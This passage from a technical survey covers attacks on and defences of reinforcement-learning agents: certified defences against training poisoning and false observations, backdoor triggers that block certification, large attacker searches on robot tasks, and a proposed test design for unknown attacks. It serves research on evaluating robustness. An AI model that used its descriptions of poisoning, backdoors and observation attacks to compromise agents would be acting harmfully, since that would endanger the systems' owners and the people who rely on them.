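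When 30% of the past records were off by 100% and the later false commands by 40%, the new method had an accuracy of 83.6% and a recall of 63.2%, compared with 71.1% and 47.3% for the comparison method. A well-chosen threshold therefore couldn't make up for a badly fitted model. Recall normally means the share of attacks detected, but these figures are consistent only if Abdeen and colleagues averaged the recall for normal and attacked commands. In that case, the new method caught only about a quarter of these attacks, with almost no false alarms, and the comparison method caught fewer than one in ten.

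The approach could also work for an agent whose detector predicts the next observation, although a neural network can't be refitted exactly after each adjustment as this linear model can. The trusted data is a harder requirement to meet, because about 40 of the 200 trusted records were examples of attacks, which an owner facing an unknown attack may not have. Trusted normal data is easier to get, and the owner can at least use it to set the false alarm rate. If a threshold causes no alarms in 300 trusted normal episodes, the owner can be 95% confident that it will cause false alarms in fewer than about 1% of normal episodes. This test doesn't measure how many attacks the detector will miss.

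### Why separate certificates don't add up

Certificates for agents also tend to cover only one phase. *COPA* and the more recent *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cover poisoned training episodes, while output bounds and smoothing cover false observations during deployment. An owner with both kinds of certificate may still have no guarantee against both attacks together.

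In the earlier example, where 50 policies vote 30 to 20 for left, left stays ahead after four poisoned episodes. Suppose output bounds prove that a false observation could also change at most four votes. Left still wins under either attack alone, but if both happen and affect different policies, right wins 28 to 22. A valid joint certificate must add the two numbers before checking whether left still wins, so here it could cover at most four changed votes in total. It would still certify only one action, not the return for a whole episode.

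*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) defines a joint certificate for classifiers as a proof that the answer is correct for every model that poisoning could have produced and every allowed change to the input. The method tracks an interval of possible values for each network weight throughout training. Every update adds the uncertainty in the gradient to the uncertainty in the weight, so the intervals keep growing.

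This limits the method to small problems. On images of the digits 1 and 7, where guessing is right half the time, it could certify 60% of answers. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.0001, about a fortieth of the usual Atari limit of 1/255. Starting from a model trained on 100 trusted examples raised the certified share. An agent that learns from millions of steps would need far more updates, so its uncertainty would have much longer to grow.

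Training attacks can target the certificate. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) presents backdoors that prevent a classifier's answers from being certified when the trigger is present. Removing 75% of one network's neurons restored certified robustness for only 38% of inputs with the trigger. If a robot stopped whenever it had no proof that its action was safe, an attacker could use such a trigger to stop it at will.

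A single defence can cover both training and deployment if it counts an attacker's influence the same way in each. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) does this for classifiers by training each model in a group on a separate set of input features and letting the models vote. An attacker who controls one feature can affect only one vote, whether the change comes in training, deployment or both. The paper compares this with an earlier certified defence that also covers both phases but relies on added noise. An attacker could exceed the largest attack budget reported for that defence by changing three pixels in the entire training set.

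For a robot, each policy would have to work with only some of the sensors. Hopper has 11 readings, so five policies would get about two each, probably too few to keep the robot upright. Even if all five agreed, an attacker who changed three readings could overturn the vote. This certificate gives no protection against the usual attack on Hopper, which changes all 11 readings slightly.

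## Comparing defences on standard tasks

Certificates are too weak to rank defences on tasks like Hopper, so researchers attack each trained agent and compare the returns that remain. The result depends on the attackers as much as on the defence. If a tester tries N attackers ν₁, …, ν_N against a policy π, then

worst-case return of π ≤ lowest of J(π, ν₁), …, J(π, ν_N).

Testing another attacker can lower the worst return found but can't raise it, so a published return under attack is an upper estimate of the true worst case. A high figure may mean that the policy is robust or that the search for attacks was poor. The tests of GRAD are an example of a poor search, because attackers with less freedom often did more harm than attackers with more.

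Suppose each attacker independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a policy's main weakness. A test with 216 attackers then misses the weakness 81% of the time, while a test with 2,328 misses it about 10% of the time.

### A search with 2,328 attackers

In their 2026 comparison of eight training methods, Andam and colleagues tested each policy against 2,328 attackers, compared with 30, 50 or 216 in the earlier evaluations they cite. Their attackers change observations within the usual budgets and come from the SA-RL, PA-AD and Robust Sarsa families. Robust Sarsa trains a network to estimate the agent's action-values, then looks for false observations that lead the agent to low-value actions.

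Each policy faced 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers. These cover 776 settings, each with three random seeds, and every attacker played 1,000 episodes. The attacks took about 1,382 CPU-hours for one method on one task, and about 33,000 for all eight methods on three tasks. The table gives returns for seven of the 24 combinations of method and task. The last column gives the standard deviation for the lowest attacked return.

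| Task and method | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 | 162 |
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 | 4,397 | 4,469 | 4,458 | 67 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 | 1,195 |
| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 2,617 | 1,526 | 1,487 | 1,525 | 314 |
| Walker2d, SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 | 2,097 |
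| Walker2d, RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 | 1,336 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 | 1,333 |

In Walker2d, SA-Reg lost 93% of its return under attack and RaC-Radial lost 17%. WocaR-RL and SA-Reg had the two highest nominal returns of the eight methods but the two lowest attacked returns, so nominal return alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a defence on this task.

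Testing with several families of attack was important because no single family did the most damage in every combination. Robust Sarsa did the most damage in 13 of the 24 combinations, SA-RL in 8 and PA-AD in 3, although PA-AD had the most attackers and Liu and colleagues describe it as the strongest attack available in 2024. Still, leaving out PA-AD would have raised RaC-Mono's lowest return in Walker2d from 1,603 to 2,667.

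In 18 of the 24 combinations, the three attack families came within 250 points of each other. When Liu and colleagues tested WocaR-RL with far fewer attackers, the most and least damaging of the same three families differed by 887 to 1,371 points, depending on the task. The closer agreement in 2026 suggests that a large search finds nearly the strongest attack in each family, although the agents also differed. A stronger attack of another kind may still exist.

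### What the averages hide

Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the episodes and averages the rest. This limits the influence of outliers, but it can also hide rare failures, which may matter most to the owner. If a robot earns 5,000 in 80% of attacked episodes but falls early in the other 20% and earns 500, its ordinary mean is 4,100 and its interquartile mean is 5,000. RaC-Radial's score of 4,849 in Walker2d under Robust Sarsa has a standard deviation of 2,002, so some episodes probably scored far below that.

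Picking the lowest of many averages causes an error in the opposite direction. With a standard deviation of 1,300, an ordinary mean over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 41 points. Even if all 2,328 attackers were equally strong, the lowest of their averages would be about 140 points too low by chance. Liu and colleagues used 50 episodes and 108 trained attackers, so this error would be more than 450 points with the same standard deviation. A tester can remove this error by rerunning the most damaging attacker on new episodes.

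### Which agents the results describe

The standard deviations in the table describe how one trained agent's return varies between episodes. They don't measure how much the result would change if someone trained another agent with the same method. Andam and colleagues trained with three seeds and reported one agent per method and task, which they chose as follows:

1. Search over training settings and keep the agents with high nominal returns.
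2. Attack these with 40 Robust Sarsa attackers and discard the agents that do badly.
3. Run the full set of attacks on the rest and report the agent that does best.

Liu and colleagues instead report the median of 21 agents, and for PA-AD they also report the best. The table shows both figures for two older defences.

| Task | PA-ATLA, median / best | WocaR-RL, median / best |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,521 / 3,129 | 2,579 / 3,284 |
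| Walker2d | 2,248 / 3,561 | 2,722 / 4,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,840 / 4,260 | 4,269 / 4,579 |
| Ant | 2,986 / 3,529 | 3,164 / 4,273 |

The best agent's return is between 7% and 58% higher than the median agent's. Many published differences between defences are smaller than this gap. The best agent's return is a fair guide for an owner who can train many agents and test them all under attack, but someone who trains only one should expect a return closer to the median.

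Selecting by nominal return first may have disadvantaged some methods. An SA-Reg agent with a heavy penalty can lose nominal return, so the first step could have removed it before it faced any attack. In the ATLA experiments, the median SA-PPO agent in Walker2d earned 4,487 without an attack and 2,908 under the strongest of six attacks. The 2026 figures were 6,129 and 401. The 2026 search was larger, but the choice of agent may also explain part of the gap.

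Training conditions also differed among the eight methods. All agents trained for 2 million steps, but SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL increased ε gradually and used its full value only for the last 500,000 steps, while the RaC methods didn't use this gradual increase. For each choice of the networks' learning rates, the search over settings covered 8 combinations for SA-Reg and about 48 for RaC-SA, so RaC-SA had more chances to produce a good agent. Some of the RaC methods' lead may come from these differences.

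### Two sets of results for WocaR-RL

Liu and colleagues reported a return of 4,269 for WocaR-RL in HalfCheetah under PA-AD. In the 2026 tests, WocaR-RL's lowest return was −89 without SA-Reg and 4,397 with it. The version with SA-Reg is closer to the original because the original also has a penalty for unsteadiness, although the two penalties weight states differently.

The training length and network may also differ. Andam and colleagues trained for 2 million steps and used two layers of 64 units. Liu and colleagues used finished models from WocaR-RL's developers and don't say how long these were trained. They describe an LSTM for HalfCheetah, but don't make clear whether the WocaR-RL model had one. So the small difference between 4,269 and 4,397 isn't evidence that either version is better, and results on the other tasks suggest that the close match is a coincidence. The next table gives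 the nominal return, then the lowest return under attack.

| Task | WocaR-RL, 2024 | WocaR-RL + SA-Reg, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,147 / 1,151 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 4,786 / 4,397 |

The attacked return in Walker2d rose by more than 1,700 points. Stronger attackers alone would have lowered all three attacked returns, so the agents themselves must differ.

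The missing penalty may not fully explain the −89 either. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty in Hopper, WocaR-RL still did better under attack than the ATLA agents. In the 2026 tests, WocaR-RL without SA-Reg had the lowest attacked return of the eight methods on every task. The larger search may have found a weakness that the earlier attackers missed, or the two implementations may differ in some other way.

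### What benchmark suites let a tester vary

A shared benchmark can remove some of these differences. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks, including the MuJoCo robots, robot arms and teams of agents. A tester can disturb the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment. They can choose the disturbance's strength and frequency, and apply it at every step, at fixed intervals or at random times. They can also combine disturbances, although not every task supports every kind.

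The benchmark accepts any algorithm as the attacker. In one experiment, a large language model received a description of the task and the current state and reward, then gave a PPO agent in Ant a false state. This lowered the agent's return more than random noise from the same range did, and attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500. But unlike an SA-RL or PA-AD attacker, the language model hadn't learned to attack this agent. Most of the other experiments use random noise or changes to the environment, so they don't measure how well an agent resists an attacker that searches for its weaknesses.

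Gu and colleagues also tested ATLA on two robot-arm tasks in which the scene changed. In one, the distance to a door and the height of its handle varied together. ATLA did worse than RSC, a method designed to cope with misleading correlations. This is a useful test for an unknown attack because ATLA had been developed for false observations rather than changes in the scene.

The experiments cover only two attack timings. In the "in-training" setting, the disturbance is present in both training and testing, and in the "post-training" setting, only in testing. As noise increased, PPO's return in HalfCheetah fell faster in the post-training setting. Neither setting covers an attack that stops before testing, which is needed to measure the lasting effect of poisoning. Users could add this case, since the software lets them disturb any chosen part of training.

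RobustRLlib covers only attacks after training. Gu and colleagues also cite a 2024 suite by Zouitine and colleagues, which focuses mainly on changes to the environment.

### A test for an unknown attack

An agent's owner who doesn't know when an attack will come needs results for four cases: no attack, an attack in training only, an attack in deployment only, and both. A tester can cover all four by training one agent normally and another under attack, then running each with and without a deployment attack. For a backdoor, the deployment attack is showing the agent the trigger.

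This design also detects conflicts between defences. Suppose the return is 100 without an attack, 90 after the training attack, 80 under the deployment attack and 50 under both. The attacks cause losses of 10 and 20 separately but 50 together, which is 20 more than the separate losses combined.

The rest of the test would work like this:

1. Keep the number of attacked steps fixed and change when they occur. Try one early block, one late block, random steps, and steps the attacker chooses. Do the same for tampering in training.
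2. Repeat the attacks at half and double the planned strength, because Schott and colleagues found that agents trained at one strength can do badly at others.
3. Let the developers use some attack families to choose their settings and agents, and withhold the others until the final test.
4. Train new attackers against the complete defence, including any detector, repair step or switching rule.
5. Report the nominal return, the training time and the compute spent on attacks, along with results for every training seed.

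Few published comparisons withhold attacks in this way. Andam and colleagues used all three families of attack to choose the agents they reported. The PROTECTED evaluation did better, training policies against PA-AD and also testing them against SA-RL and Robust Sarsa. Liang and colleagues trained GRAD agents against learned changes to their actions, then tested them with up to 20% of actions replaced at random, a disturbance absent from training. The agents did better than two defences designed for altered actions.

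Training time is also worth reporting because it can differ widely between defences. In the Atari experiments by Liang and colleagues, training on 6 million frames took about 35 hours with SA-Reg, 17 with RADIAL and 18 with WocaR-RL.

In the full test, attacking both agents with 2,328 attackers for each of ten training seeds would take about 27,600 CPU-hours per method and task. That is 20 times as much as in the 2026 evaluation, and varying the timing or strength of the attacks would add more. To reduce the computation, evaluators could run a small search on all the agents and the full search only on the median and worst ones.

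The next table shows, for several defences, which parts of this test the main experiments cover. For BIRD, "training only" means the backdoor is present but the trigger never appears.

| Defence | Training only | Deployment only | Both | Timing varied | Attackers fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight methods compared in 2026 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GRAD | No | Yes | No | Only how fast perturbations change | Yes |
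| PROTECTED | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Detect-and-denoise | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Filtered policy gradient | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| MLAH | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robust Decision Transformer | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| BIRD | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |

None of these rows has a "yes" for all three attack phases. An older experiment by Behzadan and Munir comes closer. They compared their original and recovered DQN agents with and without a deployment attack, but used only one attack method.

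### How far the results carry over to larger agents

The policies in the 2026 comparison are very small. The HalfCheetah network, with 17 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 6 outputs, has about 5,700 weights. The ranking of the defences changed even among three robots with networks of this size. RaC-Radial had the highest attacked return in Hopper and Walker2d but the second lowest in HalfCheetah. Adding SA-Reg to RADIAL or WocaR-RL helped more consistently, which gives some reason to expect that it would help larger agents, but not to predict by how much.

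Wu and colleagues list scalability among the open problems for defences, and it is a problem for the tests too. In the 2026 evaluation, each SA-RL and PA-AD attacker trained for 2 million steps, as many as the agent. With the Robust Sarsa networks included, the attackers for one agent trained for about 4.2 billion steps in total, about 2,000 times as many as the agent. That much training is practical for a simulated robot that trains in two or three hours, but not for an agent that takes weeks on many processors.

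Larger observations also make attacks harder to learn. Liang and colleagues point out that when observations are images, the attacker may have a harder learning problem than the agent. A large agent could therefore keep a high return under attack because the attackers learned poorly, and its owner could mistake this for robustness. One check is to plot the lowest return found so far against the compute spent on attacks. If the curve is still falling when the budget runs out, the true worst case is probably lower than the last point. A flat curve is more reassuring, but in Go, new attackers kept beating programs that had learned to resist the old ones.
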